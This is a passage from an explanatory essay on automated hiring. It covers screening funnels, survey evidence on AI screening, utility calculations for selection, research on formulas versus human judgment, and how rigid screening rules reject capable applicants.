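# Automated hiring: whether it is efficient to let machines decide, and where simple screening rules misjudge applicants

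## What is automated hiring, and what would make it efficient?

Automated hiring is the use of software to choose, or help choose, among job applicants. Software can reject applications that lack a required certificate, rank the rest, hold interviews and, for some simple jobs, send offers to applicants no manager has met. Pressure to use it has grown with the number of applications. US companies now receive nearly three times as many applications for entry-level positions as in 2022, according to *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). The article points to a slow job market and to AI tools that make applying easy.

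Supporters expect automation to save money and remove human prejudice from hiring decisions. Critics reply that the criteria are crude and exclude people who could do the job well. Both can be right about the same system, since a filter can be cheap and consistent and still misjudge many applicants. So it matters how much harm those errors do, and to whom.

### One application, stage by stage

Suppose an insurer wants to hire 20 claims handlers and receives 1,000 applications, including one from a woman who has worked in a hospital billing office for six years. Her application enters a hiring funnel, a sequence of stages (application, screening, interview, offer). The employer drops some of the remaining applicants at each stage.

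Software may have played a part before she applied. Randstad (2025), a staffing company that surveys German personnel managers with the ifo economic research institute, found that among the firms using AI in recruiting, 70 percent used it to write job advertisements and 55 percent to place them.

Her form and résumé go into an applicant tracking system, the software an employer uses to store, search and filter applications. A program breaks the résumé into fields such as employers, dates and skills, and mistakes can start at this step. The review *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (Zhao and Wei, 2026) lists badly read scans and rare job titles among the problems that can keep a qualified person from appearing in any later search.

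*Key findings* (2026), from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data-protection regulator, describes how employers use yes-or-no "kill questions" at the very start of an application, such as whether the applicant has the right to work in the country or holds a required qualification. A wrong answer ends the application immediately.

If the applicant gets through, a scoring program may compare her résumé with the job. Stanford HAI describes an arrangement in which the employer sends applications to an outside vendor, whose model makes a prediction about each one and returns a label, "recommend" or "do not recommend". Other employers use a test at this stage. One company in the ICO report receives around 10,000 applications for 100 apprentice and graduate places, and asks everyone who meets the basic requirements to complete an assessment of personality traits. The company's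 reason is that school-leavers have little on their résumés to compare.

For the interview, the applicant might answer set questions on video. Some of the employers who spoke to the ICO had software score the transcripts, and some had it evaluate the language, tone and content of speech to predict personality types. The regulator saw nobody using biometric data, to detect emotions for example. A chatbot can also conduct the whole interview, but in Germany in 2025 only about 6 percent of firms that used AI in recruiting did this, according to Randstad's survey.

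At the insurer, a manager would probably meet the last few dozen people and pick 20. Some parcel and warehouse employers skip that step. By 2021 the delivery company UPS had dropped the in-person interview for entry-level package handlers, who until then had waited a couple of weeks for an offer. Hsu (2021), in *UPS introduces an expedited hiring process*, reported that the company had nearly reached its goal of 100,000 seasonal workers and had hired most of them in about half an hour each. Two years later, UPS (2023) reported that most people went from application form to offer in under 20 minutes, and that nearly 80 percent of seasonal positions required no interview. In 2026 Amazon was advertising jobs that required neither a résumé nor an interview. A person may still review an application when there is no interview, though 20 minutes leaves little time to do so.

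The order of the stages matters because an applicant rejected early never reaches the later stages. As Zhao and Wei put it, errors at an early stage limit what later stages can recover. If the insurer's filter looks for the words "insurance claims" and the woman's résumé has "hospital billing", she won't get an interview, so even the company's best interviewer can't correct the mistake.

### What kind of judgment, and how much authority

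"AI screening" covers at least three quite different things.

A screening rule is a condition that a person writes and software applies literally, such as holding a degree, having three years' experience or mentioning a certain program. Zhao and Wei describe the early search systems built on such rules as easy to check but brittle, because they missed synonyms and skills that applicants had but didn't name.

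A learned model scores applicants by patterns in data on earlier applicants or employees, without anyone writing down the criteria. It might give the woman credit for hospital billing if people with that background had done well at the insurer, even though no manager had thought of it. The scores depend heavily on what was recorded. Clicks and applications are plentiful but reveal little about the quality of a match, while hires are few and come late. Zhao and Wei warn that improvement on clicks and applications doesn't show that selection has improved.

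A large language model is an AI system, trained on text, that can read applications, hold interviews and write assessments. It can relate billing work to claims work without any data from the employer, and it can give a reason for its score. That reason may read well but rest on something that isn't in the résumé. When a résumé has little detail, a model that fills in the gaps risks adding false information about the applicant.

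Real systems mix all three. An employer may apply a fixed rule on work permits, rank applicants with a learned model, summarize their applications with a language model, and then show the recruiter a single number.

A program's sophistication doesn't determine how much it is allowed to decide. An employer may let software decide an application based on one yes-or-no question, yet use an elaborate language model only to write notes for a recruiter. There are three degrees of automation. Software may advise a person who decides every case, reject some applicants on its own and leave people to choose among the rest, or make every decision, including the offer. A decision to reject, advance or hire is fully automated if software makes it and no person reviews the individual case. An employer can therefore fully automate its rejections while managers make every hiring decision.

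Software meant only to advise recruiters can end up rejecting applicants. Suppose the insurer's software ranks all 1,000 applicants and a recruiter reads from the top until she has 50 good ones. The software has in practice rejected most of the other 950, because nobody will open their files. The ICO found that some employers it spoke to may class a tool as decision support when it is actually making the decisions, and that the problem was clearest when they rejected people.

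Research so far offers little support for the last degree of automation, where the machine decides everything. Zhao and Wei coded 40 representative works on recruitment systems by how much each let software do, and none established that software can safely make the final employment decision. They chose the 40 for variety and did not search exhaustively, so this gap in the evidence does not prove that software cannot do so safely.

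### How often does nobody look?

Most published figures don't directly measure automated hiring. In December 2025 SHRM, the US-based association of personnel professionals, asked its research panel about AI, and 39 percent said their HR departments had adopted it. Only 27 percent reported using it in recruiting. Among organisations with at least 5,000 employees, 60 percent used AI somewhere in HR. Large employers also receive many applications, so the share of applicants who encounter such software is probably higher than the share of employers that use it.

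Stanford HAI, by contrast, puts the share of US employers using AI screening tools to sort and rank job seekers at 90 percent. SHRM's sample is unweighted and comes from its own panel, so its 27 percent is not a national estimate either. But the gap is so wide that the two figures must rest on different definitions of AI or of an employer. A keyword filter in an applicant tracking system would be enough for a company to count as an AI user under one definition but not under another.

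The results of these polls depend heavily on the wording and the sample. *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI* (Bramwell, 2026) reported a March poll of 1,000 US hiring managers for the résumé-software company Resume Genius, in which 79 percent said their companies used AI somewhere in hiring and 35 percent said they used it to screen or rank applications. When Resume Genius polled again in June through the same survey firm, the figures were 87 and 58 percent. AI screening can hardly have spread that much in three months. Part of the jump may have come from the sample, since the March poll took only people directly responsible for hiring, while the June poll also included other members of hiring teams.

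Two polls asked about rejection without human review, and their results differ widely. In MyPerfectResume's *AI Is Now Deciding Who Gets Hired & Who Gets Cut*, a March 2026 survey of 1,000 US personnel staff, 65 percent said AI automatically rejects applicants before a person sees them, and 14 percent said it rejects more than half. In the poll that Bramwell reported that same month, 19 percent said AI screens out some candidates using rules set by people, and another 6 percent said it can advance or reject people with limited human review, for a total of 25 percent. It would be unwise to rely on either poll, because both came from companies that sell résumé-writing tools, which customers have more reason to buy if they believe a machine reads their résumés first.

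Better evidence comes from a regulator that looked at how the tools worked. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired*, which summarises the same British inquiry, draws on conversations with more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026, and concludes that many of them were likely relying on solely automated decisions. The employers volunteered, the ICO did not audit them, and it gives no percentage. Even so, these firms were willing to show a regulator what they did, and some had not realised that their software was making decisions. The finding does not cover kill questions, because the ICO holds that a static rule involves no evaluation and so produces no "decision" in the legal sense, although applicants who fail one are still rejected.

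Nobody has a good count of how often employers reject or hire applicants without human review. It is likely that rejection without review is common where employers receive many applications, and that simple rules account for a fair share of it. Hiring without review is probably rare outside hourly work.

### Efficient for whom?

For an employer, a hiring method is efficient if the value of its hires' work, minus the cost of finding them, is higher than under the alternatives. That cost includes delays and the supervision of software. *Here's how AI is benefiting high-volume hiring* (Tilo, 2026) reports on a study by the recruiting-software vendor iCIMS and a research firm, which found that AI had reduced the workload of recruiting teams in 75 percent of organisations. The most frequent source of friction, at 41 percent, was a greater need for oversight or validation, so some of the saved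 time goes back into checking.

Applicants judge efficiency differently. They spend hours applying, they wait, and they want a fair chance at work they can do. Suppose the insurer asks all 1,000 applicants to complete a 40-minute recorded assessment. The insurer might pay a few dollars for each one, but the applicants spend about 670 hours in total, and 980 of them get nothing for it. The insurer saves money partly because applicants now do some of the work unpaid.

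Efficiency can also be judged for the economy as a whole, where a large gain to employers can shrink to very little. In the 1980s the psychologist John Hunter estimated that American employers would gain $79.36 billion a year if the public employment service referred job seekers in order of their scores on an ability test. A committee of the US National Academies reviewed this estimate in *Evaluation of Economic Claims*. It put the plausible gain to the employers concerned at between $1.5 billion and $10 billion, and said that even this would not be a gain to the country, because the people those employers turned down would work for somebody else. "One firm's gain is another firm's loss," it wrote. A single firm can fill its posts from the top tenth of the ability range, but a whole economy has to employ more or less everyone.

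Matching, which means placing people where their particular abilities make the most difference, can make the economy richer. Using its own cautious assumptions, the committee estimated a potential gain of around 1 percent of national product if every employer used tests in the best possible way, though it considered all such figures highly speculative. Software that frees recruiters' time also benefits everyone, provided it doesn't simply shift the work to applicants. But when two insurers use ever better rankings to compete for the same 20 good claims handlers, most of one insurer's gain is the other's loss.

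### What a better choice is worth

For the employer's side of the account there is a standard formula. Hubert Brogden published the core of it in 1949, and Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser added the cost of testing in 1965. Cabrera and Raju, in *Utility Analysis* (2001), set it out in a form equivalent to this:

yearly gain = (number hired × validity × average standard score of those hired × SDy) − (number of applicants × cost per applicant)

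Validity is the correlation between applicants' selection scores and their later job performance. It is 0 if the score predicts no better than a lottery and 1 if it predicts perfectly. The average standard score is how far the average hire's selection score lies above the average applicant's, in standard deviations (the usual unit of spread). If scores follow a normal curve and the employer hires from the top down, this number depends only on the selection ratio, the share of applicants hired. It is about 0.20 when the employer hires 9 in 10 applicants, 1.76 for 1 in 10, and 2.42 for 20 in 1,000. SDy is the money value of one standard deviation of performance, roughly the difference in the value of a year's output between an average worker and one who outperforms 85 percent of colleagues.

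SDy is the hard one to estimate. Cabrera and Raju cite a rule of thumb of 40 to 70 percent of salary, but also report that supervisors who try to estimate the figure directly give very different answers. The National Academies committee thought 20 percent was more accurate for the ordinary jobs it was considering. SDy also depends heavily on the kind of work. Workers on an assembly line all produce about the same amount because the process limits how much they can vary, whereas two leaders of an advertising team may differ enormously. In one of Cabrera and Raju's comparisons, a weak predictor (validity 0.25) in a job with an SDy of $30,000 is worth $7,243 per hire, while a very strong one (0.65) in a job with an SDy of $5,000 is worth only $3,139.

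The formula measures the gain over picking people at random, which few employers do. To judge a switch from recruiters to software, an employer would instead compare the two on validity and cost per applicant.

As an illustration, suppose the insurer has 1,000 applicants for 20 posts and an SDy of $10,000, which is 20 percent of a $50,000 salary. If software screens each applicant for $25 less than recruiters do, it saves $25,000. A full point of validity is worth $484,000 a year (20 hires × 2.42 × $10,000), so each hundredth of a point is worth $4,840. The insurer therefore breaks even if validity falls by about 0.05 ($25,000 ÷ $484,000). If the recruiters' judgment correlated 0.30 with performance and the software's correlates 0.25, the insurer gains almost nothing. If the software's correlates 0.35, the insurer saves the $25,000 and gets about $24,000 more in better work.

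Even 0.05 is generous to the cheaper method, because the insurer saves the $25,000 once but employs the weaker hires for as long as they stay. The National Academies committee used an average stay of 3.6 years, which it counted as 3 after discounting later years. At 3 years, a fall of less than 0.02 cancels the saving. The cost of legal compliance would also reduce the $25 saving.

By contrast, having more applicants per post raises the break-even. At the same $25 and $10,000, the one-year break-even is about 0.09 for the graduate scheme with 10,000 applications for 100 places, because there are 100 people to assess for every hire. Saving on assessment therefore makes most sense where there are the most applicants per post.

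At the opposite end, where an employer takes nearly everyone, selection hardly matters and isn't worth much money. If a parcel firm accepts 9 in 10 applicants for a season's work at $6,000, with an SDy of $1,200, an interview with a validity of 0.30 adds 0.30 × 0.20 × $1,200, or $72 per hire. Some applicants will also take another job while the firm arranges the interview. This is probably a large part of why UPS could drop the interview without apparent harm. The evidence that no harm followed is thin, though. A company representative told Hsu that there had been no notable problems with the process or the new hires, but the report gives no comparison with people who had been interviewed.

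These calculations treat validity as known, but most employers don't know it. With 20 hires, chance alone moves a measured correlation by about 0.2 in either direction, so the insurer could not detect a fall of 0.05. Moreover, 56 percent of the SHRM respondents said they do not formally measure the success of their AI investments. The saving appears in the recruiting budget within a month, while the loss is spread over the work of 20 people, where nobody can tell it from bad luck.

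### The good applicants whom nobody sees

A false rejection is the rejection of an applicant who would have done the job well. Employers almost never learn of one. The insurer will know by the spring if three of its 20 hires are hopeless, but it learns nothing about how the 980 others would have performed, because they never started the job. The hospital billing clerk may have been the best claims handler among them, but the insurer will never find out. In the MyPerfectResume survey, 47 percent of respondents said that AI may have filtered out people they would have advanced, but they were guessing, because they had not opened those applicants' files.

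Bad hires lead to complaints and false rejections do not, so a manager who learns from visible mistakes will tend to add requirements to a filter and seldom has a reason to remove one. To find out how many good applicants its filter rejects, the insurer would have to let some of the people it screens out go further and see how they do.

The employer's loss from a false rejection is how much better the rejected applicant would have been than the person hired instead. Where good applicants are plentiful, that difference is small. If 300 of the insurer's 1,000 applicants could do the job well, the insurer must reject at least 280 of them whatever method it uses, because it has only 20 posts.

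When an employer has many applicants, a filter no better than a coin toss can do so little damage that nobody notices. Suppose the insurer tosses a coin over each application, discards half of them unread, and hires the 20 best scorers from the 500 that remain. It has probably lost about ten of its top twenty scorers, yet the average standard score of its hires drops only from 2.42 to about 2.15. With a validity of 0.30 and the same $10,000, this costs around $16,000 a year, or $800 per post, and the insurer has 500 fewer applications to assess.

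False rejections matter more when capable applicants are scarce. If only 25 of the 1,000 applicants can do the work and the filter wrongly rejects half of them, 12 or 13 remain for 20 posts. The insurer must then leave seven or eight posts empty or fill them with people who cannot do the job, so each false rejection loses it close to the full value of a good employee.

The billing clerk loses the same job whether there were 24 others like her or 299, and the employer's formula leaves out her loss. How much the rejection harms her depends on whether other companies screen the same way. If every insurer decided by its own coin toss, she would get past one of them before long, but if they all look for the words "insurance claims", she fails at each of them for the same reason.

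## Why can a fixed rule choose better than an experienced manager?

Psychologists have compared experienced people with fixed rules for more than 70 years, and the rule usually chooses better when both have the same good information. This may seem surprising, because a person can consider everything about an applicant while a rule treats everyone alike. A manager who opened the billing clerk's file, for example, might notice that hospital billing resembles claims work, but a keyword filter never will.

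### Two ways to combine the same facts

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, a book about forecasting what people will do. Meehl distinguished collecting facts about a person from combining them into a prediction. In clinical prediction, someone looks over the facts, perhaps discusses them with colleagues, and forms an opinion. In statistical (or mechanical) prediction, a formula turns the facts into a score the same way every time. The formula can include an interviewer's impression if the interviewer records it as a number.

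The book counted between 16 and 20 studies, and in all but one the formula did about as well as the people or better. Many more studies followed. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled research on human health and behaviour and found formulas about 10 percent more accurate on average. Formulas were substantially better in 33 to 47 percent of the studies, depending on the analysis. In most of the rest the two methods were about equally accurate, which still favours the formula if it costs less.

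For hiring, the main source is a 2013 analysis by Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*. They pooled 25 samples of workers and students for whom both a formula and human experts had made predictions from the same kinds of information. The experts knew the jobs and organisations, and in many cases they had more information than the formula did. These are the average correlations with later results at work:

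| Outcome | Samples | Formula | Formula, strictest estimate | Expert judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 9 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Advancement | 5 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Results in training | 2 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.16 |

A formula fits the people whose data produced it better than it will fit new applicants. When the strictest estimate corrects for this, the formula's advantage disappears for predicting advancement, but most of it remains for predicting job performance.

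On the assumptions used earlier, if the insurer's formula had a validity of 0.44 and its recruiters 0.28, the formula would be worth about $77,000 a year more across the 20 hires. If the formula's validity were 0.40, it would still be worth $58,000 more, over twice the $25,000 the insurer could save through cheaper screening. These figures are only a rough guide, because the job-performance samples covered fewer than 1,400 people and most came from assessment centres, where assessors watch candidates work through simulated tasks. Claims handlers are rarely assessed this way.

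### Crude formulas do well too

In 1979 the psychologist Robyn Dawes showed in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* that an employer often doesn't need a lot of data to find the right weight for each fact about an applicant.

One of Dawes's examples was the psychology department at the University of Oregon, where teachers had rated 111 graduate students some years after admission. The department knew each student's score on an entrance test, earlier grades, and how selective the student's previous college was. A formula with carefully fitted weights correlated 0.38 with the teachers' ratings. When Dawes put the three measures on a common scale and added them up, the correlation was 0.48. The admissions committee's ratings correlated 0.19 with the teachers' ratings.

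The last number is uncertain because the committee's ratings were comparable for only 23 of the students. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the committee, which had already turned away the applicants it liked least, so its ratings of the remaining students had less room to differ. But a cleaner test gave the same result. Eighty graduate students at the University of Illinois tried to predict the first-year grades of 90 others from ten facts about each. On average, their predictions correlated 0.33 with the actual grades. Weighting the ten facts equally gave a correlation of 0.60, and none of the 80 judges did better. Random weights averaged 0.51, as long as each fact counted in the right direction.

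Random weights work because scores that weight the same facts differently still tend to agree. Suppose two facts, X and Y, are unrelated to each other and both help to predict performance. One employer scores applicants by X + 2Y, another by 2X + Y. The employers disagree about which fact matters more, but their scores correlate 0.80, so they will mostly favour the same people. If the facts tend to go together, as test scores and grades do, the scores agree even more closely.

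Most of the skill lies in choosing which facts to consider and knowing whether each counts for or against an applicant, and Dawes thought people were good at that. People are much worse at combining those facts into an overall judgment. In a study that Dawes describes, expert doctors examined tissue samples from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded a set of features for each, and then rated the overall severity. Their overall ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the features they had recorded did predict survival. An employer could similarly have interviewers score each answer, then add up the scores to get the applicant's overall rating.

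A fixed rule doesn't need data on thousands of past hires to choose better than an experienced manager. Kuncel and colleagues suggest that small employers take their weights from published research, or average several experts' opinions about what matters in the job. Either would suit the insurer, which cannot estimate much from 20 hires.

### The same facts, weighed differently

People lose accuracy mainly because they are inconsistent. A recruiter at the insurer may overlook one applicant's weak test score because of an impressive career, then an hour later reject another with the same score and a similar career. Each decision feels like attention to the individual, but the difference between them is noise if it has nothing to do with how well the two applicants would handle claims.

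Researchers can measure how much accuracy a recruiter loses through inconsistency by building a formula from her own decisions. They use her past ratings to work out how much weight she gave each fact on average, then apply those weights to every applicant. Dawes reports that such a formula regularly predicts better than the person it copies. Average validity rose from 0.33 for the Illinois judges to 0.50 for their formulas, which used the same information but weighted it consistently.

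The arithmetic is straightforward if her departures from her usual weights are unrelated to performance:

validity of her judgments = validity of her usual weights × her consistency

Consistency is the correlation between the ratings the manager gives and the ratings her usual weights would have given. If her usual weights have a validity of 0.40 and her consistency is 0.70, her judgments have a validity of 0.28. Her inconsistency reduces her accuracy by nearly a third, even if all her beliefs about the job are correct.

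When the manager departs from her usual weights, she may have spotted something in one file that makes them inappropriate. But Kuncel and colleagues cite earlier research that typically found little or no insight beyond a simple formula, so on average the departures make her choices worse. They consider averaging several people's ratings the most promising way to improve human judgment, since one recruiter's stray reactions partly cancel another's.

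Experience doesn't correct this, because managers never find out how the people they rejected would have done. They also seem to have chosen well when a hire succeeds after six months of good training, even if the training made the difference. *Hiring, Algorithms, and Choice* (Bhargava and Assadi, 2024) describes a rare check on rejected applicants, at a medical school. Most of the difference between the students the school initially accepted and those it initially rejected came from preferences the admissions committee formed through interviews. The two groups later showed no significant difference in dropout rates or clinical performance.

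### Fifteen employers and a three-colour test

The most informative study of ordinary hiring is *Discretion in Hiring*, by the economists Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018). It uses records of nearly 266,000 hires at 15 firms. The workers did simple service jobs on their own, similar to data entry, test grading or call-centre work. The firms constantly struggled to keep workers. Half of those who left had stayed no more than 99 days, although the firms had first paid for weeks of training.

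An outside company supplied an online test of technical skills, personality, reasoning and responses to situations at work. The company had compared earlier applicants' answers with their later performance to find which questions predicted success. The test rated 48 percent of applicants green, 32 percent yellow and 20 percent red. The firms encouraged their hiring managers to consider the colour, but managers could hire whomever they liked.

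Because locations began using the test at different times, the economists could compare people hired with and without it in the same month, while allowing for lasting differences between locations. Workers hired with the test stayed just over 25 percent longer, and the share who lasted a year rose by 7.5 percentage points. Managers kept the final say throughout, so the 25 percent measures the benefit of giving managers a score, not of replacing them with the test.

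The economists then looked at overrides, which they call exceptions. A manager makes an exception by hiring a yellow applicant while a green one from the same pool is not hired, or by hiring a red one while a yellow or green one is not. The economists counted all such pairs and divided by the largest number the manager could have made, because otherwise a manager who had hardly any greens to choose from would look stubborn. Suppose five greens and five yellows apply for three posts, and the manager hires two greens and one yellow. Three greens were passed over for the yellow, which makes three exceptions. Hiring three yellows and no greens would have made 15, so this manager's rate is 3 out of 15, or 20 percent.

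The average override rate was 22 percent, and some managers were consistently well above it. At the same location and with similar applicants, a manager whose rate was one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed 6 to 7 percent less time. Introducing the test lengthened employment by about 26 percent at a location with an average override rate, but by only about 9 percent at a location one standard deviation above the average.

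Managers who overrode the test more often ended up with worse hires. Hoffman and colleagues infer from this that managers often overrode the test because they were biased or mistaken. A single override can't show this, since the manager may have learned something in the interview that the test missed. But if managers overrode the test only when they knew better, those who did it most would have had the most useful knowledge and should have made the best hires. Some individual overrides may still have been right, but the bad ones outweighed them.

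Another possible explanation is that the managers who overrode most often happened to have unusually weak greens to choose from. The economists checked this by looking at applicants whom a manager had passed over one month and the firm had hired later. Passed-over greens stayed about 4 percent longer than the yellows hired before them, though a difference that small could be chance. The result was clearer for reds. Passed-over greens stayed roughly 14 percent longer than the reds hired before them, and passed-over yellows 12 percent longer.

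Another weakness is that the records don't include job offers. If every green applicant turned the job down, a manager who then hired a yellow one would appear to have ignored the test. This is less likely to have happened in pools with at least as many green applicants as posts, and the pattern held when the economists kept only those pools.

A more serious objection is that length of employment doesn't measure productivity. A manager might sensibly hire someone who will leave early but work very fast. The economists also had data on output per hour for about a quarter of the hires, at six of the firms. Managers who overrode the test more often did not get faster workers. Their hires' estimated output was slightly lower, but the difference could easily have been zero. The test did not reliably raise output per hour either, and applicants it rated green worked no faster than those it rated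 red. But it was good at predicting who would stay, and managers who overrode it lost some of that benefit without getting faster workers.

The result may not apply to surgeons or sales directors. Hoffman and colleagues say that a manager's private impressions may be worth more in complex jobs or in teams. They cite research in which expert reviewers recognised good scientific proposals whose quality was not evident from the applicants' CVs and other measurable facts. The managers in their own study also generally didn't supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes.

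### Hiring teachers by exam

Teaching is skilled work, and its results are at least partly measurable. *Rules versus Discretion in Public Service* (Estrada, 2019) compared Mexican teachers hired through a standardised exam with teachers the union chose at its discretion. The union's choices did considerably worse on value added, which is how much students improve beyond what their earlier results predict.

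This supports the rule, but perhaps for a different reason. An earlier draft, Estrada's *Rules Rather Than Discretion* (2014), describes the case as rent extraction, the use of control over something valuable for private benefit. If the union was handing out posts to suit itself, the problem was self-interest rather than noise, and better judgment would not have helped. An exam helps because it removes the union's opportunity to hand out posts this way.

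The quality of the rule also matters. Bedoya, de Hoyos and Estrada (2023), in *Rule–based civil service*, studied a nationwide reform of teacher hiring in Mexico. The reform reduced the number of discretionary hires, who tended to be among the least skilled. It also improved the rule-based route, where cognitive skills came to count for more. Part of the benefit therefore came from replacing a weaker rule with a better one.

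### The broken leg

Meehl also described a case in which anyone should overrule the formula. Suppose a formula gives a 90 percent chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, and then we learn that the professor has just broken a leg. The formula doesn't include broken legs because they are too rare, but this one clearly means the professor will stay home.

The insurer would have good reason to override its rule if an applicant for billing clerk lost their internet connection halfway through the test, or if a top scorer turned out to have a conviction for insurance fraud. A feeling that someone "didn't seem hungry for the job" doesn't justify an exception, because interviewers have such feelings about many applicants and nobody at the insurer has checked whether they predict anything.

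In practice people override the formula far too often. The managers in the three-colour study made, on average, 22 percent of the exceptions they could have made, which is hard to explain by rare and decisive facts. Kuncel and colleagues suggest letting experts make only limited adjustments to the formula's score, and recording the reason for each one. The insurer could then check, a year or two later, whether the people hired against the score had done better than their scores implied. Few employers could answer that today, and the record would also benefit a manager who does have good instincts.

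Bhargava and Assadi defend the manager's role on different grounds. They accept that people predict badly and that algorithms may predict better, but argue that choosing whom to work with has value in itself, and that working life may be worse without that choice. An employer that agrees could keep its interviews for this reason, but it should accept any loss of accuracy and not expect the interviews to produce better hires.

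### Making overrides cost something

An employer can allow some overrides and forbid others. Alex Frankel's *Selecting Applicants* (2021) analyses a firm that hires on both hard and soft information. The firm can check hard information, such as a test score, for itself, but it has to trust the manager for soft information, such as an impression from an interview. The manager may know something useful and may also have favourites.

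How much freedom the manager should get depends on the mixture. Hoffman and colleagues use a similar model, in which the manager's satisfaction with a hire is

(1 − k) × value to the firm + k × personal appeal to the manager

and k lies between 0 and 1. Personal appeal can also stand for the manager's honest mistakes. If k is 0, the manager wants exactly what the firm wants and should have a free hand. If k is 1, the manager pays no attention to performance and the firm should simply follow the test. Most managers presumably fall somewhere between, and there a limited freedom can beat both extremes.

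Suppose the insurer's manager wants to override the ranking for six of the 20 posts. Two of the overrides are for people the manager rightly believes are better than their scores, each worth $5,000 a year more than the applicant they would displace. The other four are for favourites, each worth $3,000 a year less. If the manager can make all six overrides, the insurer loses $2,000 a year compared with following the test. If the manager is limited to two, the insurer gains $10,000 a year if they go to the two better applicants, but loses $6,000 if they go to favourites. A limit therefore helps only if the manager cares enough about performance to use the overrides well.

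Frankel finds that the best contract is sometimes a simple one that lets the manager hire any group of applicants whose average test score is high enough. Suppose the insurer requires an average of 80. The manager could still hire the billing clerk with a 60, but the other 19 hires would then have to average just over 81. The lower an applicant's score, the higher the others must average, so a manager who is sure about the clerk will accept the tradeoff, while one who merely likes her probably won't. A minimum score of 65 for every applicant would exclude her however well she interviewed.

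### Why this is no defence of an untested filter

All of these results concern scores based on some evidence. The company that supplied the three-colour test had compared answers with later performance before it rated anyone. Dawes's equal weights work only if each fact is related to the outcome and counted in the right direction. The insurer's search for the words "insurance claims" has no such evidence behind it, and somebody may have chosen it because it sounded sensible. Common requirements such as degrees and years of experience vary a good deal in how well they predict performance.

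Unlike a filter, the formulas that beat the experts mostly added up the facts about an applicant, so a strength could make up for a weakness. Under such a formula, the clerk would lose some points for her missing insurance experience, but her six years of billing work and a good test could win them back. A filter would reject her for one missing phrase, regardless of her other qualifications.

A filter's consistency does not make up for this. The filter treats identical résumés identically, so its consistency is 1, but if the phrase has nothing to do with handling claims well, its validity is 0 and so is the product of the two. For the recruiter who kept changing her mind, the product was 0.28. She would also have let through some applicants like the clerk, while the filter rejects all of them.

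## Where do simple screening rules reject people who could do the job?

Most screening rules start from a more sensible idea than the search for "insurance claims", but they can reject capable people when an employer turns a tendency into a requirement for every applicant. It is reasonable to think that graduates learn quickly, or that someone who has done similar work will need less help in the first month. Some applicants without a degree or similar experience could still do the job.

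### How a sensible idea becomes a bad filter

Employers use a degree or three years' experience as an easily observed proxy for a quality they cannot see directly. A weak proxy deserves a little weight, but a screening rule treats it as certain. Suppose the insurer keeps only the more experienced half of its applicants. Years of experience has a validity of about 0.07 (the evidence comes later in this section). If experience and performance both follow normal curves, the rule rejects 48 percent of the applicants who would be better than average at the job. A coin toss would reject 50 percent of them. Keeping the top half on a measure with a validity of 0.42 would reject 36 percent.

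A cut-off also separates applicants who are nearly identical. If the insurer requires three years' experience, it keeps an applicant with 36 months and rejects one with 35. Suppose applicants' experience has a standard deviation of five years. At a validity of 0.07 and the SDy of $10,000 used earlier, the extra month predicts about $12 more in work per year. Every employer has to draw a line somewhere, and the insurer's 20th and 21st choices may be nearly equal too, but it has compared those two on everything it knows, whereas under the three-year rule it rejects applicants on one fact.

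Simple rules also don't let an applicant's strengths make up for a missing item, as the billing clerk's case showed. Suppose the insurer marks five qualities out of 20 and requires at least 10 for each. The clerk gets 5 for insurance experience and 18 for each of the other four, a total of 77. Another applicant gets 10 for everything, a total of 50. The rule rejects the clerk and passes the other applicant, although adding up the marks would put the clerk far ahead. Some requirements have no substitute, such as a driving licence for a lorry driver, but most items on a typical list do.

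Finally, using several rules together increases the share of capable applicants who are rejected. Suppose an employer has five rules, each of which wrongly rejects 10 percent of capable applicants, and failing one rule doesn't change the chance of failing another. A capable applicant's chance of passing all five is 0.9 to the fifth power, or about 0.59. The five rules together therefore reject about 41 percent of capable applicants, although each rule looks fairly harmless on its own. Ten such rules would reject about 65 percent.

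Real rules are seldom independent. A woman who spent two years nursing a parent has a gap in her employment, fewer years of experience and perhaps no mention of the newest software on her résumé. Dropping one rule doesn't help her, because another still rejects her. The overlap does reduce the number of good applicants the employer loses. If all five rules rejected exactly the same people, the total would stay at 10 percent.

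How much this hurts the employer depends on how many capable people apply. If screening rejects 41 percent of them, the insurer still has 177 candidates for its 20 posts when 300 apply, but only about 15, too few to fill the posts, when 25 apply.

### What employers believe about their own filters

The 41 percent is calculated from an assumed rate of 10 percent. *Hidden Workers* (2021), a report by Fuller, Raman and colleagues for Harvard Business School and the consulting firm Accenture, is the best-known attempt to find out how often screening rules reject people who could do the job. In early 2020 they surveyed 2,275 senior leaders at companies with at least 50 employees in the United States, Britain and Germany. A few months later they surveyed 8,720 workers who were, or had been, unemployed for a long time, working fewer hours than they could, or outside the workforce but able to work.

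Among employers with recruiting software, 88 percent said their hiring system filtered out high-skill candidates who could do the job but did not match the exact criteria in the job description. 94 percent said the same about candidates for middle-skill jobs.

These figures record what executives believe, and nobody checked them against the rejected applicants. They also combine the answers "always", "often" and "sometimes", and roughly three in ten employers chose only "sometimes". Even an employer with an excellent filter ought to give that answer, since no selection method is perfect. The 94 percent could include both an employer that wrongly rejects 1 percent of capable applicants and one that rejects 60 percent. Accenture contributed its expertise free of charge, and Fuller disclosed being a paid member of one of its programmes.

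People wrote the screening rules, often a long time ago. In the survey, 72 percent of employers said that for middle-skill jobs they reused the existing advertisement or changed it slightly. Fuller and colleagues describe new requirements building up around the old ones. Employers don't seem to think all of these are necessary, since 47 percent of the leaders said that half or fewer of their recent middle-skill hires had met every requirement in the advertisement. The software isn't to blame for bad criteria, but it makes them matter more, because a recruiter can quietly ignore a silly requirement, while software applies it to every applicant until somebody removes it.

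To get beyond opinions, one has to ask whether people who fail a given rule really do worse at work.

### Degrees

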